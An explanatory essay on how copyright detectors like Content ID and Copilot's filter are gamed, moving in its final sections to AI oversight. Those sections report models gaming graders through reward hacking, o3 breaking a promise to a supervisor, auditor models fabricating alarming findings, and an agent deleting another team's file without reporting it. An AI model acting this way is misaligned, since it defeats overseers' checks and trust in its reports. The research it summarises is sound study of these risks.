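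Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. The video usually stays online, and someone who never earned money from it loses nothing when the owner collects the ad revenue. YouTube doesn't mediate disputes, and it warns that if an uploader disputes a claim without a valid reason, the owner may request removal of the video, which can put a copyright strike on the account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes automatic copyright filters, argues in a white paper quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* that creators give up the revenue, or avoid lawful reuse, to keep their accounts safe. The statistics also leave out creators who cut a clip before uploading.

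Uploaders object far more often when they have more to lose. They contested 9.9 percent of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 20 times the Content ID rate, TorrentFreak reports. Part of the gap probably comes from the quality of the web-form requests, since YouTube's staff judged more than 6 percent of them to be likely false claims of ownership.

The 67 percent doesn't measure accuracy either. YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the owner releases the claim or doesn't respond within 30 days, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. In a study of 29 claims cited by Arnórsson and colleagues, owners released eight and let the other 21 expire. Some of those owners may have known they were wrong, and others may not have thought a few cents of ad revenue worth a response.

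Disputes also can't reveal infringements that the filter missed, because nobody complains about a claim that they didn't get.

### An audit with known answers

A better way to measure accuracy is to upload works whose legal status is already known. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with thousands of private videos, each with a soundtrack and a blank screen. Their paper is a preliminary draft. They uploaded the two sets of videos below in late 2023, and the filter may have changed since.

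| What they uploaded | Videos | Flagged | Claims that named the right work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted commercial recordings | 4,000 | 54.7% | 97.9% |
| Free recordings of old classical music | 790 | 45.4% | 92.6% |

When Content ID made a claim, it nearly always identified the music. But it missed 45 percent of the protected recordings and flagged 45 percent of the recordings that nobody should have been able to claim.

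The misses come largely from gaps in the database. Content ID flagged about 90 percent of the recordings from major labels and roughly half of the others. YouTube says it gives direct access only to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of work that users upload often, so small labels usually have to pay an intermediary. Some small labels may also have chosen not to use Content ID. Copyright owners are free to tolerate copying, so some of these misses may not be errors.

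The classical pieces were all out of copyright, and the performers had released their recordings under licences that let others reuse them. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID. Even so, 295 of the 417 claims were for rights in a recording, and all 295 were matched to the wrong recording. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 performance by somebody else.

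This is a small mistake about the level of abstraction. The 2010 performer owns only that performance, and the suite is in the public domain. Two performances of the same notes sound alike, so the filter in effect matched the composition and then enforced a right that covers only the recording. With a stricter threshold, the filter might distinguish the two performances, but it would probably also miss more copies that had been compressed or recorded in a noisy room.

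Arnórsson and colleagues trace many of the wrong flags to incomplete or unverified information about who owns what. YouTube doesn't require owners to enter a copyright's expiry date. *Out of Tune?*, an earlier summary of the audit by Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert, puts more of the blame on "copyright trolls", who claim works they don't own.

The 45 percent figure for wrong flags applies to 790 classical recordings, many of them from one museum's collection. Most YouTube uploads are very different, so the figure does not show that 45 percent of all Content ID claims are wrong. The audit also tested only whether a work was protected or open to claims, not whether a use was fair, so even a perfect score would not show that Content ID can distinguish piracy from criticism.

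### Article 17 and the Court of Justice

US law doesn't require YouTube to run a filter like this. Platforms there avoid liability for damages mainly by removing infringing uploads that owners report and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The European Union went further in Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, which makes large upload platforms directly liable for what their users post. A platform without a licence can escape liability only if it shows that it made "best efforts" to get one and to keep out the specific works that owners had identified, and that it acted quickly on notices and tried to stop the same work from being uploaded again.

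The article never mentions filters, but it's hard to see how a platform with millions of uploads could comply without them. It also forbids blocking everything that matches. Cooperation between platforms and owners must not prevent users from posting lawful material, and the directive protects quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Under these standards, whether a video is a parody depends on how it uses the borrowed material, which a fingerprint doesn't record.

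Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duties as a violation of free expression. The Court refused in Poland v Parliament and Council (C-401/19), decided on 26 April 2022. It accepted that the duties in practice force many platforms to screen uploads automatically, and noted that nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. It also accepted that such screening restricts free expression, but found the restriction justified because the directive limits what filters may do.

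Two of those limits matter most for the question of levels. First, a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content and might therefore block lawful speech. The Court noted that platforms only have to make best efforts to stop infringement, but must ensure that lawful uploads are protected. Second, a platform doesn't have to block material if it would need to independently assess the content to find it unlawful.

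These limits seem to keep judgments about abstraction out of automatic blocking. A platform can recognize a whole film from the owner's file, but to decide whether another film copies its plot in too much detail, the platform would have to make the kind of assessment that the Court excused it from. The owner can still complain about the second film, and a person can then look at it, since Article 17 requires human review when a user challenges a decision to block.

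The Court didn't say how many mistakes a filter may make before it stops distinguishing "adequately". No filter could meet a standard of zero mistakes. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, had proposed in 2021 that platforms should block in advance only when an infringement is manifest, as with an identical or equivalent copy. That would help with a reposted film, but not much with a two-minute video containing 20 seconds of it, since those 20 seconds are identical whether the video is a review or a collection of favorite scenes.

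### Germany's fifteen seconds

Germany had already tried to solve this problem with numbers. Its law on upload platforms took effect on 1 August 2021, nearly nine months before the Court's ruling. Under that law, an automatic filter has to treat some uploads as presumably lawful and leave them online while any complaint is pending. An upload qualifies if it uses less than half of the other person's work, combines it with other content, and stays within one of these limits:

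- 15 seconds of film or video
- 15 seconds of audio
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes for a photograph or graphic

Pictures are exempt from the "less than half" condition because half a photograph is rarely useful. The numerical limits apply only to uploads that make little or no money. A user who goes over a limit can still get the presumption by marking the upload as legally permitted, provided it meets the other conditions.

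A program can check all four numbers, but not whether a use is a parody or a quotation. The law therefore replaces a standard with a rule, but only for automatic blocking. If the owner complains, the standard applies again, and a 12-second clip can still be found to infringe. Platforms must also pay authors for the presumed uses, so authors are paid even when the presumption is wrong.

The numerical limits produce errors in both directions. Fourteen seconds is long enough for the chorus of a song or the only goal of a football match. The filter has to let through a video that plays that chorus behind holiday photos, even though the uploader isn't quoting or mocking anything. A critic who needs 40 seconds to explain how a song changes key is probably making a lawful quotation, but loses the automatic presumption and has to know to mark the upload. Marking doesn't help a parody that follows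 a short song from beginning to end, even if the parody is lawful, because it uses more than half of the song.

The limit for pictures is the strangest because it is based on file size. A photograph may be over the limit at full quality and under it once compressed, although both files show the same composition, light and faces.

The drafters could defend the limits by saying they only decide who has to wait while a complaint is handled. The owner waits if the filter lets an infringing clip through, and the critic waits if it blocks a lawful one, though a review of a new film loses much of its value in a week. The limits are also public, so users can deliberately stay under them, which is an advantage over a fingerprint threshold that only the platform knows.

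But all four limits depend on the filter first finding a piece of the original. The cheese-shop version of "Forty Grams" contains none of the original's sentences, so it uses zero characters and always passes.

### Filters on code assistants

Companies also filter what their AI systems produce. Article 17 doesn't cover open-source platforms such as GitHub, but GitHub has offered a filter for its coding assistant, Copilot, since 2022. If a customer turns it on, the filter compares each suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with the public code on GitHub. It then hides suggestions that match or nearly match.

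That is close to Germany's 160 characters, and it has similar weaknesses. The filter may miss a copied routine if all its variables have been renamed, even when the routine's structure is what makes it original. It may also hide a standard routine that programmers all write the same way because no other way is efficient. *Altai*'s second step would remove such code from the comparison, but a filter that only checks for matches has no such step.

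In *Altai*, a filter of this kind would probably have reached the same results as the courts, catching the copied code in OSCAR 3.4 and passing the rewritten OSCAR 3.5. But it would also have passed the rewrite if Computer Associates had owned an original structure and the eight programmers had followed it step by step.

Mistakes also do less harm here than on YouTube. If the filter wrongly hides a suggestion, the programmer loses a few lines of code that are easy to write another way. A wrongly blocked video may be the uploader's finished work.

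### What the Ninth Circuit decided about Copilot

In September 2026 an appeals court ruled in a case about AI coding assistants reproducing code without credit. The programmers who sued had published code on GitHub under licences that let others reuse it on conditions, commonly that any copy keep the author's name and copyright notice. They alleged that Copilot sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without that information. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, which forbids intentionally removing or altering such "copyright management information" without permission.

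The trial judge, Jon Tigar, had dismissed this claim because he read the section as requiring identicality. Under that reading, the work from which someone allegedly removed the information has to be identical to the original (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*), so a single changed line could matter a great deal. The question on appeal was whether the section contains this requirement (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Doe 1 v. Github*).

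The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September, focusing on the words "remove or alter". Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the panel that Copilot creates new works that never had a notice, rather than taking the notice off an existing copy. On this reasoning, a programmer needs facts showing that someone removed her name from a copy to win, even if Copilot's code closely resembles hers and lacks her name.

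The programmers saw Copilot's output as their code with the notice missing, while the court saw the same output as new code that never had a notice. The court based its view on how Copilot produces text and on the verb in the statute, so it didn't have to decide how similar two programs must be before one copies the other's expression.

They left a good deal open:

- *Ordinary infringement.* The programmers' remaining claims were one under the DMCA and two for breach of contract, so the panel didn't decide whether Copilot's output infringes the copyright in anyone's code.
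- *Training.* The programmers also had an "input" theory, which concerned the code that went into the models. The panel refused to consider it because they had forfeited it, so another plaintiff could still raise it.
- *Similarity as evidence.* Close resemblance can still help to prove that someone removed a notice, according to Lee (2026), in *Doe v. Github*.
- *The licences.* The appeal concerned only the DMCA claim and didn't resolve the contract claims.

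The panel ruled on what came out of Copilot and declined to consider the theory about what went into it, so Lee's headline claim that the ruling "saves AI training" goes too far. Lee works for CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief on the winning side. The 150-character filter is still useful after the ruling, because long verbatim copies would be the easiest evidence for a plaintiff who did sue for ordinary infringement.

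### What if a filter judged non-literal copying?

All of these filters look for literal or nearly literal matches, except for Content ID's comparison of melodies. Suppose a platform for stories built a detector that judged scenes and plots, to catch the cheese-shop version too. Suppose 1 upload in 200 infringes, and the detector catches 90 percent of infringements and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. That would be impressive accuracy for a judgment on which juries and appeals judges disagree.

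Out of 200,000 uploads, 1,000 infringe, and the detector catches 900 of them. It also flags 9,950 of the 199,000 lawful uploads, so only about 8 percent of its 10,850 flags are correct. Lawful uploads are so much more common that a 5 percent error rate among them produces more flags than there are infringements.

Catching more infringements would hardly help. If the detector caught all 1,000, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9 percent. The error rate on lawful uploads matters much more:

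| Lawful uploads wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,950 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 1,990 | 900 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 995 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.05% | about 100 | 900 | 90% |

For nine out of ten of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one in every 2,000 lawful uploads. Nobody has shown that a program can judge non-literal copying that accurately, and the usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem. On a test set with equal numbers of infringing and lawful works, like the 120 images that Liu and colleagues made for CopyJudge, 95 percent of the original detector's flags would be correct. With the same error rates, only 8 percent would be correct on the platform, where infringing works are much rarer.

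Wrong flags would also affect some uploaders more than others. Suppose one lawful upload in ten is a parody, a review or a story full of stock scenes, and the detector flags half of those but no other lawful uploads. It would still wrongly flag only 5 percent of lawful uploads, but someone who writes parodies would have about half their work flagged.

It's hard to see how blocking every story the detector flagged could satisfy the Court of Justice. Human reviewers could check the flags instead, but they would have to read about 11 lawful stories for every infringing one. If the platform published a dispute rate, the detector might look accurate. At Content ID's rate of 0.51 percent, the 10,850 flags would lead to about 55 disputes, even though 9,950 of the flags were wrong.

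## How are these detectors gamed?

People game these detectors in two ways. A copier can change the details that the detector compares and keep the rest, so that a real violation goes undetected. A claimant can describe a work so generally that other people's independent works appear to match it. AI models can also learn to game a detector, without anyone intending it, when developers use its output as a training score.

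### Copiers and claimants

In *Nichols*, Hand called the copier's changes "immaterial variations", which would cover the new sentences in the cheese-shop version of "Forty Grams". But calling a change immaterial assumes a level of abstraction. New sentences are immaterial if copyright protects the scenes but decisive if it protects only the text.

Claimants leave details out instead, as Anne Nichols did in 1930 with her table of emotions. The Second Circuit rejected a more recent attempt in *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024), where an owner of part of the rights in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" argued that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" infringed them. The two songs match if you reduce them to a four-chord progression and the syncopated rhythm of the chord changes, but so do many other songs, and the court held that the combination was too commonplace for anyone to own.

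In an automatic system, there may be nobody to raise that objection. The Australian musician Sebastian Tomczak posted ten hours of white noise he had generated to YouTube, and by early 2018 it had received five copyright claims. Stretches of white noise sound much alike, so a fingerprinting system has very little to distinguish them by.

Warner Bros. relied on an even less detailed description, the title. Its software searched for the studio's films on Hotfile, a file-hosting site, and deleted the results without anyone opening the files. A search for the film *The Box* also removed an audiobook about cancer treatments with those words in its name. Hotfile countersued under a US law that penalizes knowingly false removal notices. In 2013, in *Disney v. Hotfile*, the trial judge found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Warner had deliberately targeted files it knew it had no right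 to remove. The parties settled before trial.

Other abusive claims misstate who owns a work, which has nothing to do with the level of abstraction. Jose Teran and Webster Batista falsely claimed the rights to more than 50,000 songs on YouTube and collected over $23 million in royalties. Both pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a court sentenced Teran to nearly six years in prison. Content ID could identify every song correctly and still pay the wrong people.

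The law does little about claims that are merely careless. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a case about a 29-second video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they demand removal. But an owner who honestly believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. The court's first opinion suggested that owners could use computer programs for part of this review, but the court deleted that passage when it amended the opinion in 2016.

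### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study the copier's side of this under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier. "Contestant" sees it and may change his features before it judges him, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance gives him +1 and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if turning a rejection into an acceptance costs less than 2. Jury does well when the classifier, applied to the changed features, gives the answer that was correct for the original ones.

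In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy "an attic full of unread books".

Jury can sometimes plan for this gaming. Suppose the school wants children from homes that had at least 100 books to begin with, and admission is worth the price of 51 books to every family. With a cutoff of 100, any family with 50 or more will buy the rest and get in. With a cutoff of 150, a family with 100 books will buy 50 more, but a family with 99 would need 51 and has nothing to gain by buying them. The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but families that started with 100 to 149 books have to buy more just to get in.

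Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal classifiers when costs have roughly this form, where the cost of each state doesn't depend on how someone reached it. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, even a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, can't be found efficiently.

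Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a fragile defense against gaming, because information about the classifier leaks and outsiders can often work out the classifier from its decisions.

Moving the cutoff works for books, because each extra book costs more money, but it works poorly for wording, because a copier with a rewording program can change every sentence with hardly more effort than changing half of them. The engineer has to compare something that is harder to change than wording.

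### What it costs to escape

Suppose a copier would spend up to 10 units of effort to get a copy of "Forty Grams" past a detector. Rewording the story takes 1 unit, inventing new scenes for the same outline takes 8, and replotting the story takes 20. Suppose also that the law protects the scenes but not the outline.

| What the detector compares | Cheapest way past it | Copier's net gain | Result |
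|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Rewording, for 1 | 9 | The infringing cheese-shop version gets through |
| Scenes | New scenes, for 8 | 2 | The copier publishes a lawful story with a borrowed outline |
| Outline | A new plot, for 20 | −10 | The copier doesn't try, and the detector flags the copy |

Nobody finds it worthwhile to escape the outline detector, so it looks like the most secure of the three, but it also flags honest works in the same genre. If 10 works share the story's scenes and another 90 share only its outline, the detector flags all 100, and only 10 of those flags are correct. A new plot would cost the makers of the pharmacist film 20, while the flag costs them 10, so they would put up with the flag.

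Language models are making all of these changes easier. If replotting cost 5 instead of 20, the copier would gain 5 by escaping the outline detector too. That wouldn't matter much, because the new story would share only a theme with "Forty Grams", which the law allows. Easier rewriting does harm only when the detector fails to compare something the norm protects.

The scenes detector does best here partly because the example assumes it recognizes scenes perfectly. A real one measures something that usually correlates with shared scenes. Any change that alters the measurement but not the scenes would add another easy way to evade the detector to the table, and the engineer may not know it exists.

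### When is rewriting compliance?

Two of the copiers in the table changed their texts in response to a detector, but only the one who reworded was gaming it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as changing the classifier's prediction without changing the true label, and improvement as changing both. Paying off a debt to raise a credit score, an example from *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), is improvement because it makes the borrower more creditworthy.

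Miller and colleagues measure a classifier's incentives by what happens to the true labels:

improvement = average true label after people adapt − average true label before

If lawful works count as 1 and infringing works as 0, the improvement among would-be copiers in the example is 1 under the scenes detector and 0 under the other two. They adapt to the words detector but their works still infringe, and they don't adapt to the outline detector at all.

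It is hard to know which changes affect the label. Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers simply contribute more, applicants can add contributions without getting any better. The company's data on past applicants may look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is as hard as discovering what causes what.

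Copyright adds a difficulty that their framework doesn't cover. A lender can in principle test whether paying off debt makes people more reliable, but no experiment can show whether new scenes make a copied story lawful. That depends on the level of abstraction at which the law protects the story. A copier who keeps the outline and invents new scenes has complied if the law protects only the scenes, but has gamed the detector if it protects the outline.

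Software companies use a procedure called a clean room to avoid copyright infringement. One team studies the original program and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. Altai's rewrite roughly followed this procedure. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a dispute over the low-level code inside processors, an engineer wrote a comparison version in a clean room. That version also resembled NEC's code, and the judge took this as evidence that the hardware's constraints explained much of the similarity between NEC's code and Intel's.

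A clean room helps because copyright forbids copying but not resemblance, which is also why the Bee Gees won their case. But the description the first team gives the second can contain protected expression if it sets out an original structure in enough detail. If a language model takes the second team's place, keeping the original work out of the prompt doesn't guarantee a clean room, because the work may have been in the model's training data.

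### Looking to the substance

Courts have long dealt with people who satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. The standard example is a tax case, *Gregory v. Helvering*, in which Learned Hand wrote the appeals court opinion.

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company that held shares in another company, Monitor. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The law gave better tax treatment to corporate reorganizations, which it defined to include moving assets to another company under the same owner's control. So Gregory created a new company called Averill, and her old company transferred the Monitor shares to it. Averill did no other business, and six days after its creation it dissolved and gave her the shares. She sold them and paid the lower tax on a capital gain.

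Every step fitted the definition, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled for her. Hand reversed the ruling in 1934. He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as they can, and he didn't hold her motive against her. But he thought a sentence could mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes", and that Congress had meant only reorganizations undertaken for the sake of a business. The Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 1935.

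In effect, Hand moved up a level of abstraction by judging what Gregory's steps accomplished together, even though each one complied with the law. This makes gaming much harder, since a taxpayer in her position now needs a real business instead of six days of paperwork. In the earlier example, this is like having to change the plot instead of just the wording.

The drawback is that people can no longer tell from reading the rule whether it allows what they plan to do. The Board, a specialist tribunal, had read the same statute and reached the opposite conclusion, so a careful lawyer in 1928 could easily have told Gregory that her plan was fine. Courts then disagreed for decades about whether a transaction needed a real economic effect, a purpose other than saving tax, or both. In 2010 Congress required both and added a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer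 hadn't disclosed the transaction, but it left courts to decide when the test applies.

A platform could do something similar by publishing a 15-second limit and letting reviewers consider all of an uploader's clips together. This would catch some people who exploit the limit, but a teacher who posts many short clips for good reasons would lose the certainty that made the limit useful.

### Models trained against a grader

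Unlike Gregory, who knew what she was doing, a language model can learn to satisfy the letter of a norm without anybody planning it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more common. If the grader is a detector, training favors whatever passes it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

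Suppose a developer uses a words-only detector to stop a story-writing model from copying "Forty Grams". At first, 10 percent of the model's stories are word-for-word copies, 10 percent are cheese-shop versions and 80 percent are original. The grader gives copies 0 because the detector flags them. It gives cheese-shop versions 1 and original stories 0.8 because Ines's author was better at plots than the model is. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its score and divides by that round's average score, which is 0.74 in the first round. The first round eliminates the copies and raises the share of cheese-shop versions to 13.5 percent. After ten rounds, the detector flags no stories, but the share that infringe has risen from 20 percent to about 54 percent, all of them cheese-shop versions.

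Real training adjusts a network's parameters and is messier than this calculation, which is the selection part of the Price equation. Biologists use the equation to track how a trait spreads when it is correlated with having more offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied it to features inside a language model during training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, but the size and course of the change differed between features.

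The story-writing model in the example can game the detector without knowing it exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this kind of result reward-hacking, meaning that the model does something its designers didn't intend and gets a high reward for it. He distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. A model can seek reward while behaving as intended, for example if it could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice. An overseer can learn little from this good behavior about what the model would do if it expected no grader to notice.

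### Measuring what a model thinks the grader wants

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed.

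Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so neither copy could imitate behavior it had read about. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it.

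Højmark and colleagues did this with an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. This is how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done.

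The researchers included a second party in the documents to fix a problem in their first trials. A model that learns only that the grader prefers a certain coding style may infer that users prefer it too, and adopt it for their sake. Giving the second party a conflicting preference rules out that explanation. When they repeated the experiment with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 kinds of programming task, the late version again followed the grader's preference more than the early one did. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The two versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

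They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions simply absorb the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the change. A bigger reason for caution is that the trend comes from a single training run. In December 2026, vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and the effect didn't appear. The effect may need more reinforcement learning than Olmo had, or it may be specific to o3.

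### Why varied training might make it worse

The post *Physics of RL* proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every kind of task, while a trick that works in one kind earns reward only there. In the post's toy mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

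Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test such arguments by measurement. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

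If that is right, the usual remedy for shortcuts, adding more varied cases, only partly works. More tasks and graders remove narrow tricks, but a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gets full marks on the new cases too, so, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalize it.

### Auditors that overclaim

Training can also produce the claimant's kind of gaming when the model being trained is the detector. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published by Anthropic, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as an auditor that questions other models to uncover hidden bad behavior. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it caught a behavior they had planted. Under these scores, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions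 it hadn't established.

Two changes fixed most of this. A judge compared pairs of investigations of the same model instead of scoring them one at a time, and half of the training cases had nothing planted in them. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 percent. Rosu and Wang found that they couldn't keep false alarms low without the harmless cases, in which a false alarm counted against the auditor. Copyright owners who send out automatic claims usually face no comparable penalty for false ones.

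## What does this imply for automated oversight of AI systems?

Overseers of AI systems face much the same problem as copyright judges, because whether a model has broken a norm often depends on how much detail they use to describe its conduct. They can borrow several designs from the courts, such as fixed rules for clear cases and human review of close ones. Unlike judges, they can also rewrite a norm as soon as a case exposes a gap in it. But they have to decide far more cases, often within seconds, about systems whose training may have shaped their behavior to pass the detector.

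### Three norms with more than one reading

Developers commonly tell models to explain a dangerous subject without giving actionable detail (detail that someone could use directly to do harm), to do a task as intended, and to respect a restriction. Each instruction has at least two reasonable readings. The last column of the table lists conduct that the narrow reading allows and the broad reading forbids.

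| Norm | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no actionable detail | Leave out quantities, parts and settings | Leave out anything that makes the harm materially easier | Explaining why an attempt failed, without figures |
| Do the task as intended | Get the result the user asked for | Get it by the kind of work the user had in mind | Winning at chess by running a chess program |
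| Respect this restriction | Don't use the blocked route | Don't reach what the block protects | Reading a blocked page from a copy on another site |

### How much detail is too much?

The first norm resembles copyright most closely because it allows a general answer but not a detailed one. OpenAI adopted it for GPT-5 in 2025 under the name "safe completions". It had mostly trained its earlier models to either answer in full or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent.

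*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of the earlier approach with two requests for the same specifications of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material from a distance. The older model, o3, fully answered the request phrased like an engineering problem but refused the one that began "Tell me how". GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request was phrased like an engineering problem. It instead suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a generic circuit model with symbols in place of numbers.

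The test in the new policy is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". For example, if a user asks how car thieves work, the model may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods. This test is a standard because the policy doesn't specify how much detail is too much. The permitted level of detail also depends on context. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it could give to someone else.

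During training, one grader scores each answer for helpfulness (*h*) and another for safety (*s*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose the graders give these scores to four answers to the same risky question.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions without the key figures | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
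| General overview with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training favors the overview. But if the safety grader were slightly more lenient and gave the second answer 0.7, that answer's reward would rise to 0.63 and training would favor it instead. The policy's text would be the same in both cases, so in practice the grader's handling of borderline answers sets the level of abstraction.

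Safe completions seem to work well on the whole. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. The two models differ in many ways besides the safety method, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in that. In that comparison, safe completions improved safety when intent was unclear and made little difference otherwise.

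The remaining mistakes also became less detailed. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Most of these figures come from automatic graders, which could miss the same errors as the graders used in training. OpenAI therefore had people who had not seen its policy compare GPT-5's and o3's answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85 percent of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3 in 32 percent. This is a useful check on what the public would accept, but a weaker one on whether an overview helps an expert, because a lay reviewer may not recognize the one sentence that gives a trained chemist the missing information.

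The overseer also has to decide whether to grade each answer or the whole conversation. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often open with a legitimate-looking pretext and nudge the model from general discussion toward tools, materials and quantities. Each answer may be only slightly more specific than the last, so a grader that looks at one answer at a time could pass them all, even though together they amount to a set of instructions. Judge McMahon faced a similar choice in the *Crave* case, when she had to decide which of the novelist's drafts made up a single work.

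Newer methods don't necessarily remove the need for someone to decide which requests a model should refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals, but doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

### What counts as doing the task?

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools) cheat on ordinary jobs. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

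*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes in its definition of cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This counts as a success when described as "freeing up space", and as cheating only if the description includes the other team.

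Cheating rates differ widely among the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Small differences between models mean less because the uncertainty is wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

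Noise can't explain a 60-point gap, and neither can the definition of cheating alone, since every model faced the same scenarios. The definition could still affect the size of the gap if some models follow instructions more literally than others. Outsiders can't easily check this because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

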